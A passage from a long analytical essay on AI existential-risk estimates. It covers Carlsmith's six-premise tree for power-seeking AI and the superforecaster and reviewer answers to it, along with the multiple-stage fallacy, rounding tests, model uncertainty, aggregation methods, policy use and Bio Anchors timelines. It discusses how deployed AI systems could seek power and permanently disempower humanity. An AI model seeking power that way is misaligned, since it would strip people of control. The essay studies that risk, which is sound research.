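In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out a risk tree for AI with six steps, which Hickman later borrowed, and gave each step a probability. Twelve invited reviewers and a group of superforecasters then gave their own probabilities, despite the difficulty of forecasting so far ahead. Nearly all of them used the same six steps, so comparing their answers shows where people disagree about AI risk and whether a shared model brings their estimates together.

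### The six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could do with more power. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). His premises and original credences were:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: 65 percent.
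2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80 percent.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40 percent.
4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65 percent.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40 percent.
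6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, which means roughly that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity: 95 percent.

Each credence after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true. Multiplying them gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Carlsmith rounded this to 5 percent and called it "highly-unstable", because his best guess moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He gave reasons for each number. On the fourth premise, for example, he expected smaller accidents to warn people before a trillion-dollar one. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of humans losing control.

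In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent. He didn't publish new credences for the six premises, so readers can't tell which had changed. All these figures are now a record of how people used the tree rather than current estimates.

### What the superforecasters and reviewers answered

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered the review's questions on their own. They then debated the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and made their final revisions in May 2023.

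The table compares the medians from that final round, in percentages, with the answers of Carlsmith and four of the invited reviewers. The forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland later worked on the AI Futures Project model, Ben Garfinkel is a researcher in AI governance, and David Thorstad is a philosopher.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
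|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65 | 80 | 77 | 65 | 30 | 75 |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40 | 58 | 75 | 75 | 15 | 0.1 |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65 | 25 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 30 |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40 | 5 | 95 | 80 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95 | 40 | 98 | 95 | 75 | 98 |
| Product of the six | 5.1 | 0.2 | 44 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.00002 |
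| Stated overall risk | 5 | 1 | 65 | 30 | 0.4 | 0.00002 |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises but much less worried about the last three. They expected people to build dangerous systems and then bring them under control. Their medians imply a 42 percent chance that the first three premises are all true, twice his 21 percent. If those three are true, their medians imply a 0.5 percent chance that the others are too, compared with his 25 percent.

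Their overall figure of 1 percent is about five times the product of their medians. Part of the reason may be that the product of the medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. One answers 20 and 20 percent, another 20 and 90, and the third 90 and 20. The median for each step is 20 percent, so the product of the medians is 4 percent. But each person's own estimates multiply to 4, 18 and 18 percent respectively, and the median of those is 18 percent.

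Some superforecasters also gave overall figures that didn't match their own premises. In the 2022 round, one gave six answers that multiply to 0.4 percent but put the overall risk at 15 percent. Another gave answers that multiply to less than 0.01 percent and an overall figure of 5 percent. Between the two rounds, the product of the group's medians fell from 0.9 to 0.2 percent, while its median overall estimate rose from 0.3 to 1 percent. More people took part in the later round, but it looks as if many of them did not multiply their answers to get their overall figure.

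The superforecasters also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They gave a 40 percent chance that AGI would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6 percent chance that a loss of control over it would, by 2200, drive humanity extinct or drastically curtail its potential. Multiplying these gives

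0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024

This 2.4 percent is more than twice their 1 percent, but the later deadline could explain the gap. If every catastrophe by 2070 involved AGI, a 1 percent risk overall would be a 2.5 percent risk given AGI (0.01 / 0.40). The other 3.5 of the 6 percentage points would then fall in the 130 years after 2070. That is plausible, since an AGI built in 2069 would have hardly any time to cause a catastrophe before 2070.

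The AGI question also counts any loss of control, even one that skips some of Carlsmith's premises, which raises the 2.4 percent figure. But it leaves out futures in which APS systems exist by 2070 and AGI does not. The superforecasters must have thought these fairly likely, since they gave APS systems an 80 percent chance of being feasible by then. So the 1 and 2.4 percent figures are compatible. The 0.2 percent from multiplying the premises is harder to reconcile with the AGI answers. It would be only 0.5 percent given AGI, so later dates and looser wording would have to explain 5.5 of the 6 points.

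The invited reviewers disagreed even more. Their overall estimates ranged from Thorstad's 0.00002 percent, or one in five million, to more than 77 percent, with a median of just under 3 percent. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the premises multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent, partly because he distrusted multiplying long chains of probabilities.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

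In 2016, Yudkowsky named the reason for that distrust the "multiple-stage fallacy," using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as his example. In August 2015, Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump needed to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, which made the overall chance about 2 percent (0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016). Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had passed four of the stages by late March 2016. Silver's numbers then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75 percent.

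Yudkowsky complained that anyone can make almost any event look unlikely by listing stages, giving each a probability and multiplying. He didn't object to the low starting figure, since Trump's success surprised many people. The multiplied probability comes out too low if the forecaster makes any of three mistakes.

One mistake is to treat a stage as required when there are other routes to the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Silver's last stage was the party convention, but Trump collected so many delegates that there was no convention fight for him to win. Carlsmith's premises also leave out some routes. For instance, researchers might build APS systems out of curiosity, even without strong incentives. His numbers give a 13 percent chance that such systems are feasible but the incentives are weak (0.65 × 0.20). If the risk of catastrophe in that case were 5 percent,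 it would add 0.65 percentage points to his total.

Carlsmith acknowledged that his estimate was a lower bound for this reason, and said he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for the missing routes. Lifland added more, putting the risk of any AI-caused existential catastrophe at 35 to 40 percent, compared with 30 percent for the six premises. Sienicki and Sienicki give the general rule that the full risk is the probability of reaching catastrophe by the route in the model plus the probability of reaching it some other way, such as a gradual loss of human control. A modeller who leaves out the second term is assuming that it is zero.

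Another mistake is to estimate later stages without properly assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures in a row. The world is equally likely to be competent, in which case each failure has a 20 percent chance, or incompetent, in which case each has an 80 percent chance. Before anything happens, each failure looks 50 percent likely, and multiplying gives 12.5 percent. But the first failure is evidence that the world is incompetent, so it raises the chance of the second to 68 percent, and two failures raise the chance of the third to about 76 percent. The right answer is

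0.50 × 0.68 × 0.765 ≈ 0.26

or 26 percent, about twice the naive figure. With six failures instead of three, the right answer is 13 percent and the naive one 1.6 percent, so the error grows with the length of the chain. Knowing the rule doesn't fully protect a forecaster. Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they see it happen, and suspects that Silver was picturing the Trump of August 2015 when he estimated the later stages.

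The remaining mistake is reluctance to give very high probabilities. If each of six steps has a 95 percent chance given the ones before it, the outcome has a 74 percent chance. A forecaster who writes 80 percent for each step, worried that 95 percent sounds overconfident, will get 26 percent. In March 2016, the market's price implied chances of around 80 and 90 percent for Trump's last two stages, and Yudkowsky remarks that those numbers would have sounded very overconfident without a market to support them.

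Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up near

1 / 2ⁿ

If each step has a probability of 50 percent, multiplying them gives about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between these figures, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

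An appendix to Carlsmith's report restates the argument in three premises, which partly tests whether the number of steps was driving his answer. If it had been, the shorter version should have given a higher probability. His credences of 65, 35 and 20 percent multiply to 4.6 percent, nearly the same as before. But this is weak evidence, because he already knew the first result and had tried to keep his probabilities consistent. Soares ran the same comparison on himself, choosing numbers quickly. He got 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six, and took the drop as a sign that he had not entirely escaped the fallacy either.

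### Why the multiplication is still valid

Carlsmith used the chain rule of probability, which extends the rule for combining two conditional steps to any number of them. For three events, it is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The rule always holds, so splitting an event into more stages cannot change its probability if every input is right. When a chain gives too low a probability, either some inputs are too low or the chain leaves out some routes to the outcome. A critic therefore has to name the wrong input or the missing route, because counting the stages doesn't refute the estimate.

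Jeff Kaufman made a similar reply after Yudkowsky called one of Kaufman's estimates an "egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman had multiplied the probabilities of everything that must go right for cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope that future medicine can revive them) to work. He replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely, and that he wanted to see more examples of the method's results before anyone called it a fallacy. One reader still doubted that anybody could properly condition each of about 30 steps on all the others. That is a reason to distrust an estimate with 30 steps, but a forecaster is more likely to condition six steps properly.

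Some events do require many things to happen. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith imagines a prediction that someone will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. A forecaster should multiply probabilities in that case, and a direct guess would probably be far too high. In the report, Carlsmith adds that stating an argument in very few premises can hide how much its conclusion requires, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. This caution fits the experiment in which people's recombined forecasts of compound events were neither better nor worse than their direct ones.

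Carlsmith's remedy is to find whatever links the stages and make it a premise. In the example of the three failures, the modeller would ask first whether the world is competent, then work out the risk in each case:

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.26

This gives the right answer without anyone having to imagine how two failures would change their mind about a third, but the modeller has to know the common cause. For AI risk, Carlsmith suggested that it could be very rapid progress, general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things.

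### Splitting survival instead of catastrophe

Carlsmith's appendix also restates the argument in terms of survival, in case people are more reluctant to agree with predictions of doom than with reassuring ones. In this version, humanity avoids the catastrophe if any of six conditions holds, such as APS systems not being feasible, the incentives being weak, or alignment not being so hard. Soares objects that this can't correct the bias he is worried about, because any one condition is enough for survival. Someone who answers 50 percent to every question gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival, which leaves the same 1.6 percent risk as before.

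He proposes splitting survival into things that must all go right. For humanity to be alive in 2070, on this version, it needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent. Soares gives illustrative probabilities, which he says are not his own:

0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

Survival now has a 22.5 percent chance, so the risk of catastrophe is 77.5 percent. Nobody has learned anything new about AI.

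The effect is easiest to see with a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything:

| What the forecaster splits | Resulting risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe, into six steps that must all happen | 1.6% |
| Catastrophe, into three steps that must all happen | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 50% |
| Survival, into three steps that must all happen | 87.5% |
| Survival, into six steps that must all happen | 98.4% |

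Carlsmith replied that humanity doesn't strictly need all three conditions on Soares's list. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, for example, and a mediocre research culture might solve an easy problem. If the chance of survival were 20 percent when at least one condition fails, the total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.20 = 0.38, and the risk would fall from 77.5 to 62 percent. Like the catastrophe tree, Soares's survival tree leaves out routes to the outcome it describes.

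If their inputs are right, a tree of catastrophe gives a lower bound on the risk and a tree of survival gives an upper bound. A forecaster who builds the two separately and gets at least 5 percent from one and at most 77.5 percent from the other learns that most of the range from 0 to 100 percent is still possible. She can then look for the futures that neither tree covers. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, some of her inputs must be wrong.

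How an argument is split into premises also affects which questions people think about. Lifland complained in his review that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask whether a particular set of AI systems would take over. Readers might give higher estimates of the risk if they asked how the world could reach a point where nobody anywhere deploys a system that takes over.

### Where the tree located the disagreement

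Lifland's final estimate of the risk was about 74 times Garfinkel's, but a reader who saw only the final figures wouldn't know why. The two differed most on the third premise, about how hard alignment is, to which Lifland gave 75 percent and Garfinkel 15. Their views on incentives were almost the same. Thorstad agreed with the pessimists that APS systems would probably be feasible, but he gave strong incentives only a 20 percent chance, where Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 90, and he gave the third premise 0.1 percent.

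The tree also let Soares and Carlsmith argue about a specific question, whether a trillion-dollar accident would prompt people to act in time. Soares doubted it would. He pointed to the coronavirus pandemic, which he called a $10 trillion warning, and predicted that governments would still not end risky research on viruses. He also thought such an accident was unlikely to come first, because few AI systems would be able to cause one without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly convincing. But he noted how strongly people had reacted to the much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and he thought an AI system that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. He was also considering changing his fifth premise to reflect a closer link between accidents on that scale and a complete loss of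 control.

Other researchers have also found Carlsmith's structure useful. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its claims about misalignment and power-seeking to his premises, so a reader can look up evidence for a disputed step without accepting his numbers.

Some of the apparent disagreement may be about what the premises mean. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the form for the invited reviewers, asked for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims". The superforecasters probably interpreted the last premise differently from Carlsmith when they gave it 40 percent and he gave it 95. That premise depends on whether a future run by AI systems could still be good, which Carlsmith regards as largely a question of ethics. Replacing their 40 percent with his 95 would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2 to 0.5 percent.

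Finding the disputed premises did not bring the estimates together. The superforecasters read the report, debated it and ended at 1 percent. Carlsmith read their reviews and moved only somewhat towards their estimate, because he found few of their arguments persuasive and wasn't sure how far to trust their skill on questions decades away. People will eventually learn whether some of the premises are true. They will find out whether APS systems are feasible by 2070, and they will see from smaller AI accidents how companies and governments respond to a warning, which is where the superforecasters and Carlsmith differed most. But they won't learn from accidents whether a world without human control could still be worth having.

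## False precision and doubt about the model itself

Multiplying rough guesses can produce false precision, a number stated more exactly than the knowledge behind it supports. Hickman's six inputs are all multiples of 5 percent, but their product is 16.1 percent. If she rounded each input to the nearest 5, her unrounded inputs could multiply to anything from 13 to 20 percent, so the last digit is meaningless. Rounding the answer fixes this, but it doesn't remove doubt about whether the six steps are the right ones, which is harder to deal with.

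### The rounding test

Precision is how finely a forecaster states a probability, and it is separate from accuracy and calibration. A forecaster who only ever says 30 or 70 percent is imprecise, but she is perfectly calibrated if the events happen at those rates. If she says 71.3 percent about events that happen half the time, she is precise but badly calibrated.

To test for false precision, researchers can round a set of forecasts and score them again. If the score doesn't get worse, the extra digits carried no useful information. The size of the loss follows from the Brier score. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *r*, her expected score is

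q(1 − q) + (q − r)²

The first term is chance, which nobody can remove, and the second is the penalty for giving the wrong number. Rounding a correct forecast of 62 percent to 60 adds only 0.0004, while rounding it to 83 adds 0.044. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes a general version of the test, which increasingly coarsens or disturbs the forecasts until the score gets significantly worse. With few forecasts, a loss as small as 0.0004 is impossible to detect, so the test can miss digits that are useful. A forecaster who wavers between 10 and 15 percent and leans towards 10 can sensibly say 12, even if she couldn't tell a 12 percent chance from a 13 percent one.

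Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, ran the test on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions for the Good Judgment Project. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal categories and moved each forecast to the middle of its category. With three categories, for example, forecasts of 70 and 95 percent both become 83 percent. Three categories correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven correspond to a scale of words such as "unlikely" that US intelligence agencies have used. Two correspond to phrases like "we judge", which show only that the analyst thinks something is probably true.

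The table gives the median increase in the Brier score, in percent, so higher numbers mean a greater loss of accuracy.

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| Trained teams | 2.4 | 11.0 | 30.1 |
| Superforecasters | 10.2 | 54.7 | 141.7 |
| Everyone | 1.2 | 7.3 | 22.1 |

Untrained people lost almost no accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to seven categories, which means much of their extra precision was false. Superforecasters lost a lot, and the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories. Their percentage losses were so large partly because they had little error to begin with. Training and teamwork predicted who benefited from precision, but education, numeracy and fox-like thinking did not after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

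Most estimates of AI risk are at the low end of the scale, where superforecasters differed sharply from forecasters as a whole. Rounding every forecast below about 14 percent to the middle of that range improved the typical score for forecasters as a whole by 0.5 percent, but made superforecasters' typical score 32 percent worse. A superforecaster's choice of 2 percent rather than 8 percent was therefore informative in a way that other forecasters' choices often weren't.

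The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier version of the study with 288 questions, grouped forecasts by whether they were made less than 29, 29 to 83, or more than 83 days ahead. Precision still helped at the longest range, though less than at shorter ranges.

These results don't show how precisely anyone can forecast a single unprecedented event, because the test needs scores from hundreds of questions. Friedman and colleagues also note that their data contain no forecasts that look several years ahead. Someone who can tell a 60 percent chance from a 65 percent chance two months before an election may be unable to tell 1 percent from 5 percent for an event in 2070.

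### The chance that the argument is wrong

A sensibly rounded estimate can still be far too confident if the structure of the model is wrong. Doubt about the structure is called model uncertainty. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for it. They start from the observation that a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe X only on the assumption that the argument behind the calculation, A, is sound. The law of total probability then gives

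P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent. A reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the argument holds, and would put the risk at 10 percent if it fails. Her overall estimate should be

0.001 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0208

or about 2 percent, twenty times the model's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so refining the model's inputs would barely change her answer. Even if the modeller cut the 0.1 percent to zero, she would still have a risk of 2 percent.

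The correction moves the estimate towards whatever the reader would believe if the argument failed, so it can lower the figure as well as raise it. With the same doubts, a model's estimate of 95 percent would fall to 78 percent, and an estimate of 10 percent would not change. The correction matters most for extreme figures, such as the one in five million that Thorstad got from Carlsmith's premises. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument for that figure is flawed, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is at least one in 10,000, or 500 times his estimate.

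Flaws on that scale are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make dosing errors about 1 to 2 percent of the time. Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use have found errors in around 88 percent of them.

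To make P(A) easier to estimate, they split it into the chance that the background theory is adequate (T), that the model built on it is adequate (M), and that the calculations are correct (C):

P(A) = P(T) × P(M given T) × P(C)

Chances of 95, 90 and 94 percent, for instance, multiply to give about the 80 percent in the example. In a risk tree like Carlsmith's, the theory includes the claim that capable AI systems tend to seek power, and the model is the choice of six premises. The calculation is simple enough to check by hand, so most of the doubt is about the theory and the model. In a large simulation, programming errors deserve more weight.

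A second argument can reduce the doubt if it is independent of the first. Suppose it also gives 0.1 percent and has a 20 percent chance of being flawed. The chance that both arguments are flawed is then 4 percent, and the reader's estimate drops from 2 percent to about 0.5 percent. Independence is hard to achieve for AI risk because so many forecasters use the same premises.

The 10 percent in the example is a holistic estimate. The reader could replace it with another model, but that model could be wrong too, so at some point she has to use judgment. When an explicit model gives a very low risk, her final answer will therefore depend mostly on tacit judgment.

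### Giving the inputs a range

Doubt about inputs is easier to build into a model. In 2022, Froolow, a health economist, did this with a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed advanced AI would be invented. Froolow asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for a probability at each step. A computer randomly picked one person's answer for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Multiplying the survey's average answers gave a risk of 18.7 percent, but Froolow's headline result from the simulation was 1.6 percent. About half of the simulated risks were below 3 percent, and about one in 20 were 50 percent or more.

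The results bunch near zero because one low answer makes the product small and a high answer can't raise it again. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and adding a sixth answer of 100 percent doesn't change the product.

But this doesn't lower the average risk. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step's probability is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent, independently of the other. The four possible products are 1, 9, 9 and 81 percent. Three of the four are below 10 percent, but their arithmetic mean is 25 percent, the same as the product of the two average inputs, which are 50 percent each.

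Froolow's 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of odds. The calculation converts each of the *n* probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back to a probability. For the four products above, this gives 12.5 percent, half the arithmetic mean.

The right overall probability is 25 percent. Among 400 worlds, 100 at each level of risk, catastrophe would strike on average in 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100. Someone who accepted bets at 12.5 percent would therefore lose money. Critics applied the same reasoning to Froolow's results. In 7.6 percent of the simulated worlds the risk was above 35 percent. Those worlds alone add at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7 percentage points, to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6 percent.

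The case for the geometric mean is stronger when several people forecast the same event from similar evidence. The geometric mean also beat the arithmetic mean in two large comparisons of ways to combine forecasts. Froolow defended it on these grounds, but accepted that the arithmetic mean was also defensible and said the spread of the results mattered more than any average.

Critics also objected to mixing different people's answers. Suppose an optimist gives 10 percent to each of six steps and a pessimist gives 99 percent. Their own answers multiply to one in a million and 94 percent, which average 47 percent. Picking between the two people at random for each step brings the average down to 2.6 percent, because it treats someone's optimism about one step as unrelated to her optimism about the next. In reply, Froolow calculated what the survey would give if each person's answers stayed together:

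| Method | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply each person's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halves the arithmetic mean, but most of the fall from 17.3 percent to 1.6 percent comes from the choice of average. A reader who saw only the lower figure would probably not guess this.

The spread can still be useful. Suppose one house in five on a street has bad wiring and a 50 percent chance of catching fire each year, while the others have a 1 percent chance. A buyer who knows nothing else should treat her risk as about 11 percent, but she would do well to check the wiring before buying expensive insurance. Froolow similarly recommended more research into whether the risk from AI is high or low. But a simulation includes only the doubts that the modeller puts in. Its spread doesn't reflect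 uncertainty about fixed inputs, like some of those in Cotra's 2020 model, or about routes to catastrophe that the model leaves out.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't act on these estimates at all. A government that restricts people, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. AI has caused no past extinctions that could support such a justification. The blogger titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that deaths AI has already caused are no substitute, because they involve today's technology and the worry is about future systems. Physicists can estimate the risk from large asteroids using theory and the frequency of small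 impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.

That leaves judgment, and people's judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that, on one view, every event is unique in some way, depending on which past events it is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but think extinction from AI is much further from any precedent than the political events superforecasters usually predict.

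They also doubt that track records can reveal who exaggerates small risks. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, Brier scores would need around a trillion events to show reliably which forecaster is better. They conclude that nobody could detect the exaggeration, but this goes too far, because researchers can look at the low forecasts separately. If someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, she has probably been exaggerating, since a true rate of 1 percent would produce that result only about 5 percent of the time. But a record on other rare events would be weak evidence about her forecast of an AI catastrophe.

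Defenders of numerical estimates reply that words hide disagreement. Friedman and colleagues recount that before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the plan had about a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. Similarly, two officials might agree that the risk from AI is "small" when one means one in a million and the other means 5 percent.

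Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, bewildered experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. But without that number, the experts could not have seen how far her idea of optimism was from theirs.

The other reply is that a government has to decide even if it refuses to name a probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials to rely on when they warned against the launch that destroyed it. Rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable in such cases, since doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a $10 trillion loss. Judged by expected cost, it is worth adopting if the chance of the loss is above

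10 billion / (0.5 × 10 trillion) = 0.002

or 0.2 percent. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the chance is lower than that.

By the same calculation, someone who puts the chance of the loss at 0.38 percent and someone who puts it at 12 percent should both support the $10 billion rule. If the rule cost $200 billion, the threshold would be 4 percent, and only the second person should support it. The objection that the probabilities are unreliable is therefore strongest for expensive policies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that the same uncertainty applies to the effect of restrictions, so they can't be confident about that either.

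Even with a reliable p(doom), this calculation would require an estimate of the rule's causal effect. If a forecaster says 1 percent because she expects governments to adopt strict rules, it would be a mistake to use her estimate as a reason not to adopt them.

### Intervals and sets of probabilities

Forecasters can also decline to choose a single number. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains interval probabilities with coins. Someone who puts the chance that an AI system produces inaccurate information at 25 to 50 percent thinks this is at least as likely as getting heads on two coin tosses in a row and at most as likely as getting heads on one. A forecaster can instead report a set of probabilities, such as the 1.7 and 16.1 percent that Hickman got from two breakdowns, without averaging them.

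*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the evidence against it. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star.

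Forecasters who give the same probability for different reasons can have different values for Belief and Plausibility. An expert who says 25 percent and thinks she has all the relevant evidence has a Belief and a Plausibility of 25 percent. Another who says 25 percent but knows almost nothing might have a Belief of 0.1 percent and a Plausibility of 99.7 percent.

This extra information makes decisions harder. If a policy is worth adopting above a 4 percent risk and the interval is 1 to 10 percent, someone still has to decide whether to act on the top, the bottom or a point in between. Intervals are also harder to score, since a forecaster who always says "0 to 100 percent" is never wrong. Lohn acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility might be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them.

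Combining experts' answers also requires choosing a rule. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain that a catastrophe will happen. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32 percent and their Plausibility is 100 percent. If they are instead 85 and 80 percent certain that it won't happen, one standard rule gives 4.2 percent for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent. Someone who reads only the combined figures can't tell how much they depend on the rule.

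## Two models of AI timelines and how they fared

Once events show what some of a model's inputs should have been, it is easier to separate doubts about its inputs from doubts about its structure. This has happened with Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 forecast of when powerful AI would arrive, and is starting to happen with *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Nobody can score either forecast's main prediction yet, but each also relied on assumptions about the years leading up to it.

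### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains in its guide *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) that she split this into two questions: how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and when anyone could pay for that much.

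To answer the first question, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation can produce general intelligence. It isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six answers, called anchors, and weighted each. The table lists them by the number of arithmetic operations they imply.

| Anchor | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
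| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All the computation in animals' brains since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covered the possibility that every anchor was too low. The "horizon" is how much experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. Short horizons run from a second to about 17 minutes, and long ones run up to about 32 years. Cotra called the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020 and mainly criticised its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*.

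For the second question, she projected three trends from 2025 onwards. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the biggest economy's output. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Together these determine the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Taking two and a half years for the algorithms, the yearly growth is

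1.41 × 1.32 × 1.32 ≈ 2.5

Combining the anchors with the trends gave about an 8 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### How a growth rate moves a date

If effective compute grows by the same factor *g* every year, the time it takes to reach a fixed target is

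years = log(target ÷ starting point) / log(*g*)

GPT-3, the most advanced language model when Cotra wrote, took about 10²³ operations to train. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts the target at about a trillion times that. If effective compute multiplies by 2.5 each year, it reaches the target in about 30 years, around 2050.

According to the Epoch AI figures that Alexander uses, effective compute has actually grown about 10.7-fold a year. Each year, developers had 3.6 times as much physical computation, and better algorithms made it 3.0 times as efficient. At the combined rate, effective compute grows a trillionfold in less than 12 years.

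Alexander puts the growth that Cotra assumed at 3.6 times a year, but this is probably a slip. It is the same number as Epoch AI's for physical computation alone, and Cotra's own trends multiply to about 2.5. It also fits her conclusion badly, since growth of 3.6 times a year would reach the target around 2042. The difference affects how much blame each input deserves:

| Trends corrected | Yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold | Date, counting from 2020 |
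|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 31 | 2051 |
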